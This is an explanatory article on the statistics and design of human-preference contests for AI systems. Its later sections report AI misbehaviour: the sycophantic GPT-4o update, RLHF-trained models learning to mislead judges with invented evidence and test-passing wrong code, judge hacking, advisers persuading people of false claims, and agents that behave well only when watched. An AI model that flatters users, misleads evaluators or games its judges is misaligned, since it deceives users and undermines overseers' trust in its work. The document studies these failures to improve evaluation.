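The correction also favours whichever chatbot is already ahead. At 0.75, a win by the first-placed chatbot counts as 1 and a win by the second as 0.625. If each wins half of their battles, the formula treats the leader as having won 62% of them. The adjusted scores therefore no longer predict how often one chatbot beats another, which is one of the main uses of a Bradley-Terry score.

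### Closed contests

Contests such as BASALT avoid most of these problems because outsiders can't vote and the organisers set the tasks, so nobody can flood the contest with favourable prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that known judges give organisers more control, but that the results may reflect real use less well.

In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' comparison, changing the leader took three reversed votes in the sample of 57,477 from Arena, but 46 in MT-Bench, a set of only 3,355 human judgements on fixed questions. This seems to favour closed judging, but MT-Bench also compares far fewer chatbots, so the gaps between them are probably wider, which would make the leader harder to displace whoever did the judging.

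A closed contest is more exposed to a dishonest judge, because each judge supplies a larger share of the votes. BASALT's busiest worker in 2022 gave 10% of the answers, while Fleisig and colleagues needed 10,000 false votes to reach the same share. Organisers can limit any one judge's influence by capping the number of answers from each judge and giving several judges the same pairs.

The list of entrants can also change who wins a closed contest. BASALT scored teams relative to one another, and KAIROS won in 2021 because its waterfalls were rated well above the other teams'. If one more team had matched its waterfall rating and been average at everything else, KAIROS's overall score would have dropped from 0.67 to about 0.48. The runner-up, obsidian, would have dropped only from 0.61 to about 0.55 and would have won. Organisers can prevent this by measuring every team against a fixed set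 of reference agents chosen before entries open.

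## How many judgements a ranking needs

Honest votes can still put entrants in an order that the evidence doesn't support. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text board with 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) came second with 1505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The margin of error was 5 points for Fable and 4 for Opus. A two-point lead means judges would prefer Fable to Opus 50.3% of the time.

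### Comparisons needed for a given lead

A power calculation shows how many comparisons are needed to confirm such a lead. Organisers first choose a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between entrants that are equal. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

With n comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the 5% level, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. Rearranging gives

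n ≈ 1.96 / δ²

Here δ is the true win rate minus 0.5, and halving it quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The 1.96 in this formula is 2.8²/4, which matches the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence.

| Lead in points | Win rate | Direct comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 240,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 56 | 58% | 300 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |

A power of 90% takes about a third more.

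Arena's ratings of Fable and Opus also draw on their battles with other models, but the two-point lead is still within the margin of error. The published margins imply an error of about ±6 points on the gap. Confirming a two-point gap would take about two million votes, roughly 20 times the 99,000 the two models had. By 22 November the gap had shrunk to one point, with the models at 1504 and 1503.

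The table assumes that every comparison produces a winner. In the battles that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". At those rates, an arena would need about 470 votes to get 300 with a winner.

### Choosing the difference to look for

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes on Arena. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, a margin that about 26 votes can detect with 90% power. But in 17.6% of pairs, it won 60% of the time or less, and detecting the difference typically took hundreds of votes. Such close pairs made up 14.2% of pairs in a dataset of generated images and 41% on a site for comparing code.

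Lee warns organisers not to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two entrants are equal. A contest with 400 decided comparisons will fail to detect a true win rate of 55% about half the time. To claim that two entrants are equally good, organisers need an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter to readers.

Lee's advice on planning is less convincing. Lee suggests collecting 30–100 decided votes as a pilot and putting the observed win rate into the formula. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full test needs about 731 votes. But 50 votes leave a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be 70%, which needs only 66 votes, or exactly 50%, in which case there is no lead to detect. It is safer to decide beforehand the smallest lead worth reporting and base the number of votes on that. A pilot is still useful for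 estimating how often judges call a draw.

Choosing prompts cleverly may not save many votes either. Lee proves that if every type of prompt separates two models about equally well, no scheme does substantially better than giving each type its normal share. If only a few types separate them, organisers can save votes by testing all the types briefly and then concentrating on those few. But this changes what the contest measures. A model that is better only at mathematics would win on mathematics prompts, even if most users never ask about mathematics.

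### Changing the leader by removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete from a dataset to change who comes first. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they start with the two closest entrants and estimate how much the gap between their scores would change if any one vote counted slightly less. They delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refit the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order changes. This check rules out false positives, but the method can miss a smaller set that would also change the order. It takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

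| Dataset | Judges | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, chat | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, chat | Machine | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| MT-Bench | Machine | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two votes from the Arena sample, one version of GPT-4 Turbo lost to much weaker chatbots, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 Turbo. Upsets have the most influence because the model adjusts strengths according to the difference between actual and expected results. If an entrant is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a win puts it only 0.05 wins above expectation, while a loss puts it 0.95 wins below.

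Huang, Shen and colleagues think MT-Bench was steadier because it has expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench was also steady with a machine judge. It had only six entrants, so the gaps between them were probably wider, and this may have helped more. The basketball results also suggest that close competition matters more than poor judging, since votes don't decide who wins a game.

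Lee also says fixed questions produce wider margins, but the published figures don't clearly support this. The better model's median win rate was 82% on Arena and about 79% on MT-Bench.

Neither human nor machine judges consistently produced more stable rankings. On Arena, rankings based on human votes usually changed after slightly fewer deletions than machine-judged ones, except in the top three. On MT-Bench, the machine-judged rankings were easier to change.

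### Worst-case deletions and sampling error

A confidence interval estimates how much the scores would vary with another random set of votes, so it doesn't measure this kind of fragility. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Random deletions mostly cancel out because some help the leader and others hurt it, while deleting the two chosen votes shifted the scores in the same direction both times.

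More votes reduce sampling error, but a close ranking can still depend on a small share of them. Suppose A beats B in 51,000 of 100,000 direct comparisons. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so A's lead is almost certainly real. Yet deleting 2,000 of A's wins, or 2% of all votes, would tie them. With a million votes and the same win rate, the margin of error would be much smaller, but deleting 20,000 of A's wins, again 2% of all votes, would still erase the lead.

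A leader that depends on a handful of votes may be ahead by luck, or may have a real lead too small to matter. Treating entrants with overlapping intervals as tied doesn't fully solve this, because deleting 29 votes from the Arena sample still changed which models were tied for first under that rule.

Organisers can run this test before publishing and read the votes it finds. They shouldn't delete a vote just because it has a large effect, since strong chatbots sometimes lose to weak ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues also suggest filtering out prompts that separate models poorly, and note that subjects such as film recommendations are subjective. Filtering would make the ranking steadier, but the ranking would no longer reflect what users ask.

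### Votes from the same judge

The power calculation treats every vote as independent, but a judge who likes tall houses will favour the entrants that build them again and again. Survey researchers measure the effect of such clusters with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

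B is the number of votes per judge, and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between judges. Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

BASALT's 65 judges in 2022 gave 3,049 answers, or about 47 each. If ρ, the correlation between answers from the same judge, is 0.05, the design effect is 3.3 and the answers are equivalent to about 925 independent ones. The correct confidence intervals would then be 1.8 times as wide as those calculated by treating all the answers as independent.

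A few judges gave far more answers than the rest, which makes this worse. Suppose the busiest judge gave 305 answers, nine others gave 110 each, and the rest split the remainder equally. Weighting each judge by their number of answers then raises the design effect to 5.2 and lowers the effective number of answers to about 590.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who judge AI answers. With ρ at 0.01, BASALT's effective number would be about 2,090. Its judges spread their answers over many pairs of entrants and four tasks, so a judge's taste for tall houses would affect only some of those answers, and 0.05 may be too high.

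Arena's early voters cast an average of 2.7 votes each, so the same correlation would have been equivalent to losing only about 8% of its votes. Outsiders can't check the current average because, as Moondra and colleagues point out, the public data don't identify voters. Organisers who know which judge cast each vote can avoid guessing ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples whole judges instead of single votes.

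### More judges, more tasks or more votes

An entrant's score also depends on which tasks and seeds the organisers happened to choose. Generalisability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each of these choices contributes to the error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its formula for people, test items and raters. Adapted to a contest with several seeds per task, it becomes

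reliability = E / (E + T/t + S/(t × s) + J/j + R/n)

E is the variance of the entrants' true strengths. T, S and J measure how much the entrants' relative strengths change from task to task, from seed to seed and from judge to judge, and R covers all other variation, including random slips. The contest has t tasks, s seeds per task, j judges and n comparisons per entrant. A reliability of 1 means the scores contain no error.

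The formula leaves out any difficulty that a task poses equally to all entrants. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that such effects move all the scores together and leave the order unchanged. The same reasoning applies to pairwise votes, but they need a version of the Bradley-Terry model that adjusts each entrant's strength separately for task, seed and judge.

Suppose E is 1, T is 0.8, S is 0.5, J is 0.1 and R is 4.

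| Tasks | Seeds per task | Judges | Comparisons per entrant | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 280 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 280 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 560 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 280 | 0.89 |

Doubling the comparisons would double the cost and achieve almost nothing. Spreading the original comparisons over eight tasks would help much more without extra judging. The numbers are invented, but large differences between tasks are realistic, since KAIROS won BASALT in 2021 with an outstanding result on one of four tasks. People's scores also depend heavily on which tasks they get, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls the most important result for tests of practical performance.

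Studies with real judges also suggest using more material. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that extra writing tasks made scores more reliable, while adding a third rater to two helped very little. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of seven synthetic-speech systems in Indian languages, needed about 1,000 different sentences to produce a stable ranking, even with 200 listeners.

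That study also found that 100 listeners were enough to rank seven systems but that five systems took about 200. Five systems probably took more listeners because the study's target, a correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, allows fewer mistakes in a shorter list. Swapping two neighbours among seven systems lowers the correlation to 0.96, which still meets the target, but the same swap among five lowers it to 0.90.

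Whether T counts as error depends on what the organisers want to claim. If the contest is only about caves, waterfalls, pens and houses, the tasks are fixed and T is not part of the error. If the winner is supposed to be the best at Minecraft tasks in general, four tasks are a small sample, and intervals that don't account for this are too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows a similar mistake with machine judges on 4,676 Arena battles. Intervals that didn't account for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions contained the right value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a slightly wrong value.

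### A contest for eight entrants

Suppose organisers want to rank eight Minecraft agents on BASALT's four tasks, with ten seeds for each. Eight entrants form 28 pairs. If every pair meets once on every seed, the contest needs 28 × 4 × 10 = 1,120 comparisons. At BASALT's average of 5.4 minutes each, that is about 100 hours of judging. Based on figures published by Milani and colleagues, comparisons averaged about five minutes for caves and waterfalls and just over six for houses.

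Each pair meets 40 times. Results against the other six entrants also help compare the two, and if all the entrants are about equally strong, the Bradley-Terry model compares them about as precisely as 160 direct comparisons would. The contest then has an 80% chance of separating two entrants if the better one wins 61% of the time. If judges call a draw as often as BASALT's did in 2022, the better one must win about 64% of decided comparisons for the same chance. Detecting a 58% win rate would take nearly twice as much judging even with no draws.

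Forty judges can divide the work evenly, with each judging every pair once. The organisers number the judges and the 40 seeds from 0 to 39 and the pairs from 0 to 27, ordering the seeds so that they cycle through the four tasks. Judge j then sees pair p on seed j + p, going back to 0 after 39. This covers every pair on every seed, and gives each judge seven comparisons per task without repeating a seed. A judge's personal taste, such as a love of tall houses, therefore affects each pair only once. The viewing order and the side on which each video appears should be random.

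The organisers add two reference entrants, an expert human player and an agent that presses random buttons. Each judge compares every entrant with one of these references, which adds 320 comparisons. Each entrant is compared with each reference 20 times, enough for a rough estimate of how often judges prefer it to the human player. That estimate remains valid when other entrants join or leave, if the recordings and the standard of judging stay the same. The organisers can also use the random agent to check the judges, by looking into anyone who often prefers it.

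Finally, each judge sees three earlier pairs again in a later session with the sides reversed. These 120 repeats don't count towards the ranking, but they help separate random slips from lasting differences in taste. The full contest has 1,560 comparisons and takes about 140 hours, or 3.5 hours per judge. Under the ITU's half-hour limit, each judge would need about eight sessions.

### Fixing the rules before judging

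Organisers should publish the analysis before anyone watches a video. The plan should settle:

- the rating model and how it counts draws
- the weight of each task
- the grounds for excluding a judge
- the smallest lead worth reporting
- when judging stops

Any of these choices can decide a close contest. BASALT's 2021 organisers calculated the overall scores differently from how they had proposed, and the original method would have produced a different winner. Even a sensible change looks suspicious if the organisers make it after seeing the results.

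The stopping rule matters because checking the results repeatedly makes a false winner more likely. If organisers test for a difference five times as votes arrive, and stop as soon as one test is significant at the 5% level, they will declare a difference between two equal entrants about 14% of the time. Testing at a level of about 1.6% each time brings that risk back to 5%. In 2021 BASALT collected comparisons until the ranking was "reasonably stable", according to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). This is a weak rule, because a ranking can look stable for a while by chance.

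Organisers can use a simulation to check whether they plan to collect enough judgements. They invent strengths for the entrants, generate votes with realistic draws and differences between judges, run the planned analysis and count how often it recovers the order set by those strengths. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 systems, with 30 comparisons per listener, and set a minimum of 80 listeners. The real study recruited 106, who made 3,180 valid comparisons.

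### Adaptive choice of pairs

The balanced plan uses some of its judgements on pairs where the result is predictable. If one entrant beats another 90% of the time, a comparison between them gives about a third as much information about the gap in strength as a comparison between equals. An adaptive contest uses early results to assign later judges to closer pairs.

Adaptive pairing can reduce the number of votes needed only slightly. In LMSYS's simulation, random pairing needed just 5% more votes. Adaptive pairing also makes it harder to give every judge the same mix of pairs, tasks and seeds, so one judge's taste can affect some entrants' results more than others. The analysis must then correct for some entrants being more likely to meet than others.

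The balanced plan is better for eight entrants, but it isn't practical for Arena, which lists hundreds of models and keeps adding more. Organisers of medium-sized contests can run a balanced round first and keep, say, a quarter of the budget for pairs that are still close. They should write the rule for choosing those pairs into the plan.

### Cycles

No number of votes will produce a sensible single order if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But cycles also appear by chance. If three entrants are equally strong and none of their head-to-head records are tied, their results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Eight equal entrants form 56 trios, so about 14 would be cycles by chance alone.

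Organisers can test whether the cycles are real by comparing how well two models fit the judgements. The Bradley-Terry model describes eight entrants with seven free numbers, while the larger model gives each of the 28 pairs its own win rate. If the larger model fits much better than chance would explain, they should publish the table of win rates along with the ranking, or instead of it.

Liu and colleagues (2025) use game theory to rate models. In their game, one player chooses prompts and two others choose models, and each model's rating depends on how well it does when all three play well. The method doesn't need a single strength for each model, and adding duplicate prompts or models doesn't distort its ratings. But it can't use as much information from other pairs as Bradley-Terry does, so its ratings would probably be very uncertain in small contests.

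### When to publish ties or ranges

In mid-November 2026, the top model on Arena's text leaderboard had 1526 points and the runner-up had 1522. Arena listed both with a possible rank of 1 to 3. The third model could have ranked anywhere from first to eighth, and the tenth anywhere from fourth to 21st. A headline is likely to give only each model's single rank and omit the range.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is stricter than testing the gap between the scores. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, two speech systems shared second place with about 1056 and 1051 points and margins of error of 2 and 3. Testing the gap would have separated them, since it was 5.5 points with an error of about ±3.6. But the researchers calculated the margins by resampling votes, not listeners. Each listener cast about 63 votes on average, so a correlation of 0.05 between votes from the same listener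 would double the error and make the gap indistinguishable from zero. Even if the gap is real, listeners would prefer the better system only 51% of the time, so a shared rank is more useful.

Organisers should therefore give two entrants separate ranks only if the gap between them is large enough to matter and its interval excludes zero, after allowing for judges who made more than one judgement. Shared ranks work well when entrants fall into clear groups. When many entrants are close, the judgements may not separate A from B or B from C, even though A is clearly better than C. No grouping is right in that case, and a range of ranks for each entrant is more accurate. Organisers can split prize money between entrants they can't separate, as BASALT could have done with its top three in 2021.

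## What a ranking can show about alignment

Even a large, honest and well-run vote directly supports only the claim that its judges preferred one system's work to another's on the tasks tested. People often use rankings to claim much more, such as that the leading system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. That conclusion depends on further claims, each of which needs evidence that votes don't supply. The table applies these claims to an agent that has won a contest for building houses in Minecraft.

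| Claim | What it says about the agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | These judges preferred its houses on these maps | The votes, with realistic margins of error |
| Performance | It builds better houses | Checks for faults that judges can miss |
| Intention | It does what people want, including what they didn't think to ask for | Later opinions from people who use the houses, and checks for damage elsewhere |
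| Reliability | It will keep doing so on new tasks and when nobody is watching | Unfamiliar tasks, and tests that the agent can't tell from ordinary use |

A score has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. A win rate can therefore be a valid measure of preference but a poor measure of intention. It can also fail to measure preference, because judges sometimes have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues say this is common for the value judgements that matter most to alignment.

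Votes are weakest as evidence of reliability. Judges vote only on behaviour they have watched, so an agent that behaves well only in front of judges would win as many votes as one that always behaves well. Judges also can't see what produced the behaviour. KAIROS, the partly scripted agent that won BASALT in 2021, also won that year's prize for the most human-like agent, which Shah and colleagues awarded based on the same kind of video comparison.

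### The case for human judgement

Shah and colleagues, who designed BASALT, considered human judging an "unavoidable evil", because almost any other way to score a hard-to-define task would need a formal definition that nobody can write. In an example from their proposal, Alice tells an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace, without realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out first. Nobody can list in advance every instruction that an assistant should question, but a person who sees what happened can recognise that it should have questioned this one.

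They make a similar argument about law. Legislators can't define "fair" or "beneficial" precisely enough for a program to check, but they could require developers to train systems to match what a reasonable person means by those words. Reasonable people disagree, as the proposal acknowledges, so somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts.

Arena asks users to judge chatbots directly because a chatbot is supposed to be useful to the people who use it. An exam measures that usefulness only if it resembles the tasks they need help with.

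These arguments are strong, because every alternative depends on human judgement somewhere, even if only that of the person who wrote the answer key. But they support giving people the final say, which is different from asking for a verdict after a minute's reading. If Alice voted as soon as the assistant replied, she might prefer an assistant that bought the necklace without any fuss. An arena would already have counted her vote by the time the rent was due and she changed her mind.

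### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

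OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the new signal may not have been the only cause.

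User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. A small number of users tried the model, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested they liked it. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. It released the update on the strength of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

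But human judgement also exposed the problem. By the Sunday after the release, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that the model was misbehaving. Flattery that pleases users in one answer may irritate them when it continues all weekend. The audience was also much larger after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against quick approval than against human judgement in general. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch if testers have doubts, even when user tests look good.

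### Training that makes wrong answers persuasive

OpenAI's account can't separate the effect of user feedback from that of the other changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment on the effect of feedback, using small models that are long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A second model that imitates people's ratings usually supplies the scores.

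In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on Arena votes or on human judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

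| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that could be wrong yet pass every test a judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

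In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut each story to so few words that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The model that supplied the reward saw none of the story. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward couldn't favour right answers, so about all that model could learn was to sound convincing.

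They restored the missing text and repeated the training with the Arena-based reward and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judging. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead.

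In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that real judges don't have time to check long documents either, and that training software commonly truncates text. These are reasonable arguments for hiding the story from the reward model, but weak arguments for hiding most of it from the model that had to answer.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the human judges still accepted many more wrong answers after the training. The experiment is best read as showing what training on approval can teach when neither the model nor its judge has enough information to find the right answer. Arena voters with legal questions often lack that information too, although today's models know far more than the ones in the experiment did.

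Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad answers with a probe, a small program that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A probe may find nothing if the model has no internal representation that its program is wrong. Organisers therefore can't assume that a method that detects deliberate deception will also detect persuasive mistakes.

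### Approval and correctness in newer studies

Later work has found similar gaps under other conditions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems, using machine judges to grade their answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, while the models' accuracy on new problems stayed roughly flat or fell.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had 25 participants in each group, people accepted more of a model's answers as correct when they could also read its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. A chatbot that argues only for its own answer may therefore win votes and leave voters worse informed.

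Neither study shows whether approval tracks correctness less closely as models improve. Testing that would require similar judges to check successive models on questions with known answers. The results could be mixed. Suppose an old model is wrong 30% of the time and judges accept 50% of its wrong answers, while a new model is wrong 10% of the time and judges accept 80% of its wrong answers. Users of the new model would believe fewer false answers (8% of all answers instead of 15%), but their approval would be weaker evidence of whether any particular answer is right.

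### Hidden-answer checks

Organisers can measure how easily judges are misled if they include some tasks whose answers they know and the judges don't. They pair a correct answer with a persuasive wrong one, hide the pair among the ordinary comparisons, and count how often the judges prefer the wrong one. In a Minecraft contest, organisers could check the game's records to find out whether an agent had damaged the village, then see whether judges noticed the damage in the video.

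In AI debate experiments, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with advice from a single system. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. Participants answered once, questioned the AI over three rounds and then answered again. The single adviser, GPT-4o, argued for whichever side the researchers assigned it.

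The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often participants agreed with the single adviser's side.

| Adviser's side | Sessions | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| False | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The adviser persuaded people of a false answer about as effectively as a true one, adding 24 percentage points in one case and 22 in the other. If the researchers had measured only persuasiveness, the adviser would have looked equally good in both cases. In debates, by contrast, the share of participants who chose the false side fell from 37% to 30%.

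In the stress test that produced the 63% figure, the researchers told the adviser to defend false claims. The result shows that people can question a system for about 11 minutes and still end up believing something false. It doesn't estimate how often wrong answers win on an arena, because contest entrants usually give wrong answers by mistake.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser barely changed it (51% before and 49% after). There were only two possible answers, so 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

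Combining group members' separate answers and giving confident members more weight raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards brought no further gain. Contest organisers could therefore collect judges' votes separately and ask how confident each judge is.

An ordinary pairwise vote shows judges two answers, as a debate does, but neither system points out the other's mistakes. Organisers could let each entrant criticise its rival's answer before the vote, although this would also reward skill in arguing. They could then use the hidden pairs to test whether the criticism helped judges or just gave them more persuasive text to read.

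A hidden-answer check can reveal a serious problem with relatively few pairs. If wrong answers win 30 of 100 independent checks, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. But the result applies only to similar questions. Judges who reliably notice a wrong date may still miss a bad medical recommendation, and the check can't be used for questions of taste, such as which waterfall is more beautiful, because they have no correct answer. The check is evidence about performance, so it can't establish that a system does what people intend or will behave the same way elsewhere.

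### An audit of the GPT-4o claim

When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, it said the model's intelligence and personality had improved, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The personality claim is partly about helpfulness, since it concerns how the model treats its users. The table compares the claim with the evidence in OpenAI's later account, including the user approval that decided the launch.

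| Claim | Evidence before release | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A small number of users seemed to like the update | Some, but OpenAI gives no figures |
| Performance | Automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good | Some |
| Intention | No specific test for sycophancy, and some expert testers had doubts | None |
| Reliability | A small trial with users | Very little |

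OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so OpenAI had already decided that pleasing users was not enough. User approval couldn't show whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, because a sycophantic model also wins approval.

A direct test could have presented the same poor business plan to the model twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. A model that praised the plan only when it was presented as the user's would have failed, even if users enjoyed the praise.

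To judge the model's reliability, OpenAI would also have needed to test it in the situations where flattery does the most harm. OpenAI later said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. A trial that measured average approval across all conversations could easily have missed a problem in the ones about personal advice.

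Given its evidence before the launch, OpenAI could have said that a small group of users seemed to like the update and that the model had done well on the usual tests.
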